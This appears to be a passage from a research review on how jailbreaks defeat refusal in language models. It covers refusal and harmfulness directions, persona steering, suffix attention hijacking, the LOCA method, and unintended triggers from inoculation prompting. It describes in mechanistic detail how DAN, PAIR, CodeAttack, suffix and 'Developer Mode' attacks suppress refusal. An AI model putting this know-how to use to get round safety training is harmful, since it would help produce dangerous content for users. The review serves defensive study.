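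The third remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the bad examples that openly asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model ties the behaviour to the instruction rather than to its general character. This stopped the misalignment on standard questions, but the instruction then worked as a trigger, as did innocent system messages of a similar form, including some that meant the opposite. Clarke and colleagues found the same thing on a smaller scale in their test-gaming experiment, where a system message that only resembled the training instruction brought out misaligned answers about 10% of the time, compared with 5% in the untrained model. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the model had written its own training answers or when the answers included written-out reasoning, and both conditions are closer to how companies use the method.

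These are not backdoors by the definition used here, because nobody tampered with anything. A tester could hardly tell the difference from the outside, and the triggers are harder to look for than a planted phrase because even the developer doesn't know they exist.

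## Measurements of internal activity during jailbreaks

If a safety-trained model refuses a plain request but answers a jailbreak that rewords it, the model's internal activity should differ between the two prompts. Researchers look for this difference by choosing a few directions in the residual stream and comparing activity along them with and without the jailbreak.

### Estimating a direction from averages

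Most of this work relies on the difference in means. A researcher runs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts through the model, records the residual vector h at one layer and one token position, and computes

d = (average h on harmful prompts) − (average h on harmless prompts)

v = d / (length of d)

Averaging tends to cancel the variation within each set, leaving the average difference between the sets. Chua and colleagues used 300 prompts of each kind. A new prompt's score is the dot product of its residual vector with v. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) computes this score with the refusal direction as v and treats it as a measure of how strongly the model represents a text as harmful.

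Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (4, 5) and (6, 3), with an average of (5, 4), and two harmless ones give (1, 1) and (3, −1), with an average of (2, 0). Then d is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v is (0.6, 0.8). The table gives scores for the two averages and two imaginary jailbreaks. It also gives the cosine similarity, which is the score divided by the length of h, because several studies report that instead.

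| Invented case | h | Score (h · v) | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmful prompt | (5, 4) | 6.2 | 0.97 |
| Average harmless prompt | (2, 0) | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| Jailbreak A | (4, −1) | 1.6 | 0.39 |
| Jailbreak B | (9, 1) | 6.2 | 0.68 |

Jailbreak A looks almost harmless on both measures. Jailbreak B has the same score as a plain harmful prompt but a much lower cosine, because it adds a lot of activity in an unrelated direction. A long, elaborate jailbreak prompt could plausibly do the same in a real model, so a fall in cosine doesn't always mean the signal got weaker.

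Each layer and token position gives its own direction, so researchers have to choose one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, computed candidate directions at all layers and kept the one whose removal reduced refusals the most on a separate set of prompts. Their choice of which direction to measure therefore already depended on an intervention, removing each candidate.

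### One vector that weakens many jailbreaks

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, applied the same subtraction to jailbreaks. For each type of jailbreak, they subtracted the model's activity on the plain version of a request from its activity on the jailbreak version, then averaged the differences over many requests. They measured activity in a middle layer at the end of the instruction, and called each average a jailbreak vector.

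The study used four older open chat models: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. It tested 25 jailbreak types, most of them from Wei and colleagues' 2023 collection, including role-play, odd style rules, requests hidden among harmless tasks, requests cut into pieces, and gibberish strings found by an optimisation program. It combined these with 352 harmful prompts and built vectors only for the types that worked, which left 12 to 14 types per model.

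The vectors resembled each other. Most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. Ball and colleagues then took 20 successful examples of each jailbreak type and subtracted one type's vector at every token while the model ran. The attack success rate was 100% before the subtraction, and the table gives the average rate afterwards.

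| Model | Random vector of equal size | Least effective jailbreak vector | Vector from gibberish suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.5% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| MPT 7B | 71.4% | 10.7% | 1.8% |

The most surprising results are in the last column. In the first three models, a vector derived only from meaningless suffixes, each optimised for one prompt, stopped every successful example of role-play, hidden requests and the other jailbreak types. Such suffixes rarely worked on MPT 7B, so its vector came from a single suffix added to every prompt, and 1.8% of the jailbreaks still worked. The random vectors also stopped about a third of the jailbreaks, but sometimes by cutting the answer off after a few words, while the jailbreak vectors mostly produced ordinary refusals. Adding a jailbreak vector to a plain harmful request,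 by contrast, made the model more likely to comply.

Ball and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaks share a component, but it is harder to say what that component does. If every successful jailbreak ultimately reduces the activity associated with refusal, every jailbreak vector will include that reduction. Subtracting any of these vectors will then push the model back towards refusing, even though the jailbreaks could have quite different causes. Some of the similarity may also come from features unrelated to safety, such as the extra length and instructions that nearly all of these prompts have. Comparing these vectors with vectors from equally elaborate prompts that fail to jailbreak the model would help to show how much of the similarity comes from such features.

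They also tested whether jailbreaks work through a common mechanism of making the request look less harmful to the model. To find a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT turn each harmful question into a harmless one with mostly the same words and sentence structure, then took the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of questions. In most of the models, activations at the end of the instruction had a clearly lower cosine similarity with this direction for successful jailbreaks than for the plain requests. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

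The size of the fall in the harmfulness reading did not predict how well a jailbreak worked. Jailbreaks that surrounded the request with harmless writing tasks produced some of the largest falls, yet one of these succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. A role-play jailbreak that worked 97% of the time on Qwen1.5 lowered the reading only a little. Ball and colleagues accept that reduced harmfulness is probably not the only reason jailbreaks work.

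Ball and colleagues' harmfulness direction may also partly represent refusal, so some of the fall they measured in harmfulness may have been a fall in refusal. They took the direction at the tag that closes the instruction, and Chua and colleagues take the refusal direction from template tokens right after the instruction. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless questions also made the models refuse. When Ball and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of the request instead, the falls were smaller in every model except MPT 7B, as expected if the direction partly represented refusal.

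### Predicting which attempts succeed

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion with a larger set of attacks. They applied 35 methods to 300 harmful prompts and collected 10,800 attempts on each of five models (Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Ministral-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B). That total presumably includes the 300 prompts with no attack applied. The typical method rarely worked, with median success rates of 2% to 26% depending on the model.

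The probes predicted whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed from the model's activity at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. The linear probes could use only a weighted sum of the activity, which amounts to a single direction. The others were small neural networks, which could also learn combinations, for instance that one signal matters only when another is low. On jailbreak methods that also appeared in the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in three models and at least 70% of the time in Gemma and Qwen. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

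Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful jailbreak methods and tested them on the tenth. The accuracy of both linear and non-linear probes usually dropped below 70%, and often below chance. Only probes on Ministral, which had no explicit safety tuning, did consistently better. The researchers infer that different jailbreaks rely on different features of the prompt.

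They also used the probes to change the model's behaviour, either by shifting the activity along a linear probe's direction or by adjusting it step by step until a non-linear probe's prediction reached a target. They kept only settings that barely changed the model's score on a general knowledge test. The adjustments from one type of non-linear probe, a network with a single hidden layer of eight units, had larger and more reliable effects than the linear ones, and worked better as a defence than a simple round of safety fine-tuning. This suggests that the signals behind jailbreak success don't all lie along one line. This alone doesn't show that each attack has its own mechanism, because a single shared mechanism could also be non-linear.

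The case for varied mechanisms rests on the probes' failure to transfer to new jailbreak methods, but that failure may have a more mundane explanation. If some methods nearly always fail and others often work, a probe can predict success well by identifying the method. This doesn't help with a method that was not in its training data, where the probe has to predict which requests will succeed when all of them use the same wrapper. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist and that their probes may have missed them.

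The two studies can both be right. Ball and colleagues tested whether one push towards refusal stops many jailbreaks, while Kirch and colleagues tested whether one measurement of internal activity predicts the success of many jailbreaks. Both results would follow if jailbreaks cause different internal changes that all lead to the same later step. A push at that step would stop many jailbreaks, but a measurement of the changes one type causes wouldn't help to predict the success of another type.

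### Three patterns in one plane

Chua and colleagues' July 2026 measurements track harmfulness and refusal separately, which makes it easier to tell apart the ways jailbreaks work. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for harmfulness and refusal are most similar around layer 12 and become less similar in later layers, where an input can therefore activate one without the other.

Chua and colleagues plotted three kinds of successful jailbreak against these two directions at layer 27. DAN prompts ask the model to play a character. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request until the target model complies. CodeAttack disguises the request as a programming task. Chua and colleagues left out optimised suffixes, so the last row of the table comes from *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which reports the earlier finding that these suffixes work by suppressing the refusal direction.

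| Attack | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| DAN (persona) | stays active | suppressed |
| PAIR (rewriting) | pushed below zero | stays active |
| CodeAttack (disguise as code) | near harmless prompts | near harmless prompts |
| Optimised suffix | not part of this comparison | suppressed |

The DAN pattern fits a broken link, in which the model detects the harm but doesn't produce the refusal signal. With CodeAttack prompts, the model doesn't detect the harm in the first place. PAIR is harder to explain because its prompts do activate the refusal direction. If activity along that direction is what makes a model refuse, these prompts should not get an answer. Chua and colleagues say that suppressing either direction is enough for an attack, but they don't explain how the model answers despite an active refusal signal.

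A single direction may not capture the whole tendency to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models along 11 refusal directions, each estimated from a different set of prompts, and found that the dominant kind of refusal varied with the direction. In some refusals the model objected on ethical grounds, in others it said that a text-based AI can't do such a thing, and in others it treated the request as unclear. A model could be active along one of these directions but not along another that matters more for the request.

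Chua and colleagues also measured internal activity while the model was answering. They built a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of its responses, one comparing harmful answers with harmless ones and the other comparing refusals with harmful answers. Along these directions, answers to DAN and PAIR prompts grouped with other harmful answers, and both signals were strong again. CodeAttack answers showed a moderate signal, still distinct from harmless text. So even when the harm in a PAIR prompt produces little signal, the harm in the model's own answer does produce one, but by then the opening words have committed the model to complying. The researchers read each type of prompt at the token where its signal peaked, which probably makes the recovery look somewhat stronger than an average over the answer would.

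The three patterns are less distinct in Qwen-2.5-7B. CodeAttack again overlaps with harmless prompts, but DAN and PAIR have moderate to high activity on both axes, and DAN is closer to the plain harmful requests. In three other model families, the directions measured during the answer kept their structure, but the separation between harmfulness and refusal at the prompt varied between families. The evidence is therefore stronger for a distinction between attacks that hide the harm and attacks that leave it visible than for the exact three-way division.

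### The persona the model has adopted

DAN prompts work by giving the model a character to play. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied how a character could interfere with refusal. They estimated a "compliant persona" direction by comparing the model's internal activity under system messages that asked for a compliant character with its activity under messages that asked for the opposite. This direction was nearly at right angles to the refusal direction (cosine −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B), so adding it does not simply subtract refusal.

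Adding it at layer 20 cut Llama's refusals on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. However, only 42.2% of the responses bypassed the refusal, while 56.2% were incoherent or otherwise broken. In Qwen, refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes the decision to refuse, but that the persona controls whether the later layers express it.

Zhong and Li's main evidence is that removing the persona direction at layer 20 brought Llama's refusals back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction at layer 22 left them at 1.6%. But they had also added the persona at layer 20, so the removal mostly undid their own change. Removal at layer 18 had no effect, as expected, because they added the persona two layers later. Stronger evidence is that adding the refusal direction after the persona, at layers 22 and 24, restored refusals to 65.5%, while adding it before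 the persona, at layer 14, restored almost none. This comparison is also hard to interpret, because with the early addition one automatic judge rated 98.1% of the answers unsafe and another found almost nothing harmful in them. Zhong and Li warn that early addition may cause a separate kind of failure.

None of the eleven conditions added a random direction of the same size either, so the experiment can't rule out that any strong push at layer 20 would disrupt refusal to some degree. It does show that refusal can collapse without a direct push against the refusal direction, but not whether a real persona jailbreak works this way, because Zhong and Li added the persona to the model's activity themselves and did not measure it during such a jailbreak.

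### The same direction in fourteen languages

Translation changes nearly every token of a request but keeps its meaning, so it is a good test of whether a direction depends on specific words. Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages and estimated a refusal direction in each. The directions were nearly parallel, and removing the English one also stopped refusals in the other languages, which would not happen if it depended on particular English words.

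The models were nevertheless far less safe in some languages. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of 572 harmful requests in English, 3.5% in German and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts, which form distinct clusters in English but overlap more in other languages. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when each point lies close to its own cluster and far from the other. Llama's score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in the four other languages they reported.

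Their results don't support this as a full explanation. Yoruba had the highest of those four scores (0.32) and German the lowest (0.22), yet Llama was more than twenty times as likely to comply in Yoruba as in German. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same mismatch. Poor separation may weaken refusal outside English in general, but something else must account for Yoruba, perhaps a weaker link from harm to refusal. Before estimating the directions, the researchers removed harmful prompts that the model wasn't inclined to refuse, so the parallel directions describe cases in which that link was working.

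### Danger or style

A difference in means includes every average difference between the harmful and harmless prompts, not just harmfulness. Harmful test sets consist largely of blunt commands, while harmless sets are more mixed, so the "harmful" direction may partly represent bluntness. Jailbreaks also change the style of a request, so they could lower the measurement along this direction only because the request is no longer phrased like the harmful test prompts.

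Good evidence supports the objection. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods based on short word sequences detected malicious prompts about as well as probes of internal activity. Controlled experiments on cleaned datasets showed that the probes had learned instruction patterns and trigger words. The probes also did poorly on prompts outside their training distribution.

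In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of grammar from that of harmfulness more directly. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 that only look harmful, all phrased as commands, and rewrote each in seven other grammatical forms. Across 16 models, the share of harmful requests that succeeded at least once in ten tries rose by 15 to 71 percentage points in the worst form. They also trained a harm probe on the commands alone and tested it on every form. The probe was right about 70% of the time whatever the grammar, so the model's internal representation of harm hardly changed even though its refusals did.

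Klerings and colleagues then searched a small model, Gemma-2 2B, for SAE features that contribute to the refusal direction and respond to grammar. One feature represented imperative verbs. When they turned it up, the model refused every harmful request that it had previously answered in another grammatical form, compared with 18% when they turned up random features. The model also refused between 49% and 66% of the harmless lookalikes. Turning the feature down on harmful commands stopped 23% of the refusals but produced harmful content in only 8% of cases. They describe refusal as a soft AND-gate that activates fully only when a request is both harmful and phrased as a command.

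The likely source is the training data. Across the stages of three open post-training collections, between 59% and 87% of user prompts ended in a command. When the researchers fine-tuned a Llama base model with safety examples in varied grammar, the attack success rate for the worst grammatical form fell from 85% to 8%, but the rate for plain commands rose from 0% to 23%.

So the objection holds for refusal, which does depend on style, but only partly for harmfulness. A probe trained only on commands couldn't stay at 70% on other forms if it had learned only the command form. It might still rely on topic words, though this is harder because the harmless lookalikes covered related topics. The 70% is also a reason for caution about the near-perfect separation reported in other studies, since some of it may disappear once the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones. Ball and colleagues' harmfulness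 direction is less open to this problem than most, because their harmless questions kept the wording and structure of the harmful ones.

### What the readings leave open

A change in internal activity can accompany a jailbreak without causing it. Ball and colleagues took their harmfulness readings only on successful jailbreaks, and Chua and colleagues' three patterns also describe successful attacks. If the harmfulness reading falls by the same amount in failed attempts with the same wrapper, the wrapper causes the fall and something else determines whether the jailbreak succeeds. Kirch and colleagues used a better design, comparing successes with failures, but their probes don't identify what the predictive signals represent.

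Even a perfect detector may rely on a signal that the model doesn't use to decide whether to refuse. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested a harm direction on Qwen2.5-1.5B, under an attack that supplies the start of the answer. As a monitor, the direction caught every attacked harmful prompt with no false alarms. Adding it to the model's activity restored refusal on 71% to 83% of the harmful prompts at the best settings, but also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of the harmless ones.

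Measurements on one model may also not carry over to another trained on the same data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 small models, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They made two copies of each model and gave all the copies the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples between the two. They then recorded how often each of the 150 copies failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Two copies from the same pretraining run had nearly the same weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.81 for separate runs on the same data, hardly higher than the 0.78 for runs on different data. The same attack template, out of 91, was the most effective against both models in only 27% of pairs from separate runs.

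These models had at most a billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent. But if the pattern holds at larger sizes, the differences between Llama and Qwen that Chua and colleagues measured could come from the particular pretraining run behind each model rather than from how the two companies train their models. Testing a single checkpoint per family isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

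## Intervention experiments on jailbreaks

Measurements can show that a model's internal activity differs between a refused request and a successful jailbreak, but not which differences cause the model to answer. To find out, researchers run the model twice on the same prompt and change one part of its internal activity in the second run. Any systematic difference in the output then comes from that change.

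### Necessary and sufficient

A part of a model is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour stops when the part is missing. It is sufficient if putting it in brings the behaviour about. Researchers usually test necessity by ablation, which removes a component or a direction while the model runs. They test sufficiency by steering, which adds a direction, or by activation patching, which copies in activity from another run. For a residual vector h and a direction v of length 1, the three operations are

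- ablation: new h = h − (h · v)v
- steering: new h = h + αv, where α sets the strength
- patching along v: new h = h − (h · v)v + (r · v)v, where r is the matching vector from the other run

In the earlier invented example of the difference in means, v was (0.6, 0.8), the average harmful prompt was (5, 4) and the average harmless one was (2, 0). Ablation turns (5, 4) into (1.28, −0.96), which has no activity along v. Even the harmless average has an activity of 1.2 along v, so ablation can put a model in a state that ordinary prompts don't produce. Patching from the harmless average gives (2, 0), and steering that vector with α = 5 gives (5, 4) again.

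Both kinds of test can mislead. If two pathways can each produce a refusal, removing one changes nothing, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it plays no part. Pushing the model's activations hard enough along some direction may also cause refusals through a pathway the model never uses on real prompts. Experiments that start from real jailbreak prompts therefore give better evidence about jailbreaks than experiments that only switch refusal on and off.

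### From one refusal direction to several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that, in 13 open chat models, the refusal direction was necessary for refusing harmful instructions and sufficient for refusing harmless ones. It also found that an actual jailbreak, the use of optimised gibberish suffixes, suppresses the spread of this direction's signal through the network.

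These results don't establish that this is the only refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for others in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They had a program adjust a vector in small steps, instead of averaging activity over prompts. Adding the vector had to increase refusals, and erasing it had to remove them without changing the answers to harmless prompts.

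The new directions had fewer side effects than the averaged ones. Erasing the averaged direction lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score on a test of truthfulness from 70.8 to 63.3, while erasing the new one lowered it only to 67.9. Across seven models, the loss was about 40% smaller with the new directions. The averaged direction evidently contains something besides refusal, which is a reason for caution about every measurement that relies on it.

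Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for regions of such directions, which they call cones. A two-dimensional cone consists of two perpendicular directions and every direction between them, as north-east lies between north and east. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although in the smaller models many directions in the larger cones had only a weak effect. Larger models supported larger cones, perhaps because their residual vectors have more dimensions and so have room for more separate directions.

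The directions in a cone could still reflect a single mechanism, even if they are perpendicular. Erasing one of two perpendicular directions leaves the activity along the other unchanged in the same layer, but the next layers compute their output from the altered vector. When the researchers erased one of two perpendicular refusal directions, activity along the other also fell in later layers. They therefore defined independence more strictly, requiring that erasing either direction leave the cosine similarity between the activity and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

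Several directions approximately met this condition and still affected refusal more than random vectors did, though each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma-2-2B, erasing four or more of them together affected refusal more than erasing the averaged direction did. Erasing several averaged directions from different layers had no more effect than erasing one. The researchers also found prompt suffixes that lowered activity along at least one of the independent directions.

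This is good evidence that refusal has more than one cause inside these models, but the number of causes is uncertain. The search accepts any vector that works, including ones that ordinary prompts seldom activate. Wollschläger and colleagues also point out that they optimised all their directions towards the same target answers, which they had produced with the averaged direction. This may have kept the search from finding very different mechanisms.

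*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* distinguishes refusing from the reasons for refusing. Its 11 refusal directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Steering along any of them still had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Ablation was more selective, since erasing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond a text model's abilities. An SAE analysis found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal and other features specific to a topic or style.

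### Separating the judgement of harm from the refusal

When adding a direction to a model's activations makes it refuse a harmless request, the direction may have made the model represent the request as harmful, or it may have produced the refusal directly. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these two explanations.

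Zhao and colleagues started from the observation that a model may stop refusing a prompt when the template tokens after the instruction are missing. This suggested that something affecting refusal happens between the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template, even though the model has already processed the whole request by the first of these positions. They took plain harmful requests that a model had mistakenly answered and harmless ones that it had mistakenly refused. At the end of the instruction, activity on these prompts resembled activity on other prompts of the same harmfulness, but at the end of the template it resembled activity on other prompts that got the same response. They interpret the first position as representing harm and the second as representing refusal.

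The difference in means at each position gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so the refusals alone couldn't distinguish them. The researchers therefore changed the question. They described what a user wanted, asked whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the outcomes with a cake and a bomb:

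| Request | Normal answer | After changing harmfulness | After adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The cake row shows that adding the harmfulness direction changes the model's answer about harm. It is weaker evidence that adding the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement, because "No" is also a word of refusal and the direction may have made that word more likely. The bomb row is better evidence that the refusal direction does not represent harm. If it did, adding it to a request about a bomb should have strengthened "Certainly", but the answer became "No".

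In a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader made the related objection that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction may work fairly shallowly, by making words that express refusal in that context more likely. Repeating the test with neutral options such as "A" and "B" would help separate the judgement of harm from a preference for negative words.

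Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high. They also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions hardly changed their internal representation of harm. Both results suggest that the weak point is the link between harm and refusal. Jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning can have a similar effect on that link, although only fine-tuning changes the weights.

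### How a suffix takes over the last tokens

Optimised suffixes suit intervention experiments because researchers can mark exactly where the request ends and the attack begins. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied 1,200 suffixes on Gemma-2-2B, combining them with 741 harmful instructions to make nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, including instructions not used to optimise them, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

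Only attention heads carry information from one token position to another, so the suffix has to act through them. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and stopped one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix, by setting that attention to zero in every layer. Nearly all the attacks failed when this was done to the template tokens just before the answer, but doing it to the answer tokens only occasionally stopped an attack.

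The route from the suffix to the template does more than make the model open with a word like "Sure". When the researchers forced the answer to begin with that word, or with spaces or random punctuation, blocking the route still stopped nearly every attack. When they supplied a longer agreeable opening, blocking it still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

They next tested whether changing the activity at the template tokens was enough to make a failed attack succeed. They formed 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack using the same harmful instruction, and copied the output of the attention heads at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Also copying activity at the first few tokens of the answer raised the success rate a little more. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding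 that safety training mainly affects the start of an answer, and it places the failure just before that.

The second test is less specific than the first because the copied output combines what the heads read from the suffix with what they read from the request and the rest of the template. The test shows that the combined signal at these few positions is usually enough, but not how much of it comes from the suffix.

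Ben-Tov and colleagues measured that share with a dominance score. The attention output at a position is a sum of vectors, and each earlier token contributes some of them. If c is the summed contribution of a group of tokens and y is the total output, then

dominance = (c · y) / (y · y)

The scores of all the groups add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0, 1) and the template tokens (1, −2). The total is (4, 0), and the scores are 0.75, 0 and 0.25. The request scores 0 because its vector is perpendicular to the total. A low score can therefore mean that a contribution is small or that it points in a different direction from the total.

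Ben-Tov and colleagues tested six kinds of suffix, including random text, formatting requests and a handwritten jailbreak, on 30 harmful instructions. Optimised suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds, and the contribution of the harmful request nearly disappeared. In one example, the request began to lose influence after layer 7, and the suffix dominated the later layers. The researchers call this hijacking. Hijacking offers a reason why activity at the end of a prompt can look less harmful during a suffix attack, since the attention heads there take in so little of the request.

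Suffixes that worked on more instructions tended to have higher dominance, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20. The pattern held among prompts that the model had refused, so successful jailbreaks alone don't explain it. The correlation is moderate, so other properties of a suffix must account for much of the variation.

The findings led to a simple defence that needs no retraining. While the model reads a prompt, the defence ranks the contributions from the user's tokens to the template tokens by attention weight and reduces the top 1% to a tenth of their strength. It can be applied without first checking whether the prompt contains a suffix. The researchers tested it on 1,500 attack prompts for each of three models and used a standard benchmark to check the models' general knowledge.

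| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Knowledge score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 56.7%, 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 57.5%, 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 67.3%, 66.7% |

The matching starting rates come from the choice of test prompts and don't mean that the models are equally vulnerable. The defence cut attack success by more than half in each model and lowered scores on a separate helpfulness test by at most about two points. This is further causal evidence for the mechanism, because the defence weakens only the strongest contributions along the proposed route. There is less evidence that it works as a safeguard, because all the attacks belonged to one family and none had been adapted to the defence. Handwritten jailbreaks dominate the template tokens much less, so the defence may do little against them.

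### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) uses a method called LOCA to study why a particular role-play prompt works for a particular request, which a mechanism common to many suffixes doesn't explain. LOCA starts with a plain harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It then looks for a small set of changes to the model's activity on the jailbreak that restores the refusal.

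Patching normally requires two prompts of the same length, but a jailbreak may be many times longer than the request. LOCA matches each jailbreak token to a request token, repeating the request's activations if the request is shorter and skipping some if it is longer. The template tokens are the same in both prompts, so LOCA matches each one to the same token in the other prompt.

The method then needs a measure of how far the model is from refusing. LOCA compares the probabilities for the first token of the answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

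gap = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is a token's probability after the plain request and q is its probability after the jailbreak. Suppose only two openings are possible, and the refusing one has a probability of 0.9 after the plain request and 0.1 after the jailbreak. The gap is then 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If a change raises the refusing opening's probability after the jailbreak to 0.8, the gap falls to about 0.04.

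A candidate change consists of one token and one SAE feature. It sets the activity along that feature's direction to the level at the partner token in the plain request, leaving everything perpendicular to that direction alone. Trying every combination would take too long, so LOCA estimates the effect of each:

estimated change in gap = slope of the gap along the feature × (activity in plain request − activity in jailbreak)

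If the slope is −0.5 and the plain request has 3 more units of activity, the estimate is −1.5. LOCA makes the change with the lowest estimate, runs the rest of the model again, recalculates all the estimates and chooses the next change. Recalculating matters because a change that looked useful at the start may add nothing once another change has had the same effect.

Kumar and Ahuja drew their prompts from Kirch and colleagues' collection of jailbreak attempts, keeping pairs in which the plain request failed and the jailbreak succeeded. On Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA restored the refusing first token with six to eight changes on average, even in early layers. It needed about nine changes in Gemma-3-27B and ten in Qwen3-8B, and worked reliably only in the later layers of those two models. In Gemma-2-2B it needed about twelve. Two earlier methods, which the researchers adapted to the task, often failed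 with 20 changes. Those methods averaged the slope over all tokens and chose every change at the start. LOCA did worse when Kumar and Ahuja removed either its separate treatment of tokens or its recalculation.

In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's prompt. By the middle layers, it mostly changed template tokens and punctuation, although some prompt tokens still mattered. Together with the blocking experiments, this supports the view that the model first interprets a request at the user's tokens and then gathers that interpretation at the template tokens.

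### A coding association in a role-play prompt

Kumar and Ahuja examined one Llama explanation in detail. The jailbreak told the model that it was operating in a privileged "Developer Mode" and asked how to obtain firearms illegally. In layer 11, two changes were enough to restore the refusal:

| Token changed | Text that usually activates the feature | Change in activity | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
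| Template token naming the assistant | harmful requests, such as violence or crime | +1.50 | 0.77 |
| Punctuation mark in the prompt | requests to write code | −1.48 | 0.04 |

These changes undo part of the jailbreak, so their signs show that the jailbreak had weakened the representation of a harmful request and strengthened that of a harmless coding request.

This is an example of a jailbreak using latent associations. A model can learn from its training data, without being told in its instructions, that people who talk about developer tools usually want help with software and that such requests usually deserve an answer. It has also learned to refuse requests that it represents as harmful. Kumar and Ahuja's interpretation is that the role-play wording activates the association with software help and weakens the one between harm and refusal, so the model treats a request about weapons like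 a programming question, even if the prompt contains no code.

The patching shows that the two changes together bring back the refusing first token, but the meaning assigned to each feature is much less certain, because it comes from looking at texts that activate the feature. When Kumar and Ahuja repeated the analysis in layer 3, LOCA needed five changes, and most of the features were hard to connect with the jailbreak. One responded to text about newsletters and website cookies, and another to descriptions of chemical companies. The last change increased a feature that usually responds to harmless questions, which should have made a refusal less likely. The researchers think they probably misinterpreted this feature.

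Two further checks would strengthen the case study. Applying the opposite changes to the plain request would test whether those changes are enough to produce the jailbreak, since undoing them only shows that they are necessary. Applying the case study's own changes to a harmless request in the same "Developer Mode" frame would test whether they restore the model's response to harm or just make it refuse.

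Relying on a single output token is also a problem because some prompts lead the model to begin with "I" whether it refuses or complies, which leaves almost no gap for LOCA to close. The first word was the same in 10.0% of the eligible Llama pairs and 5.5% of the Gemma-2 pairs. Kumar and Ahuja therefore had an automatic judge assess complete answers for 50 Llama prompts, and LOCA again stopped more jailbreaks than the earlier methods.

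LOCA worked equally well when the researchers paired the user's tokens at random. They suggest that most tokens in the plain request carry a similar safety signal, so activity from any of them works. If so, LOCA can identify where the jailbreak is sensitive to a change, but which words it pairs explains very little.

### A jailbreak in a commercial model

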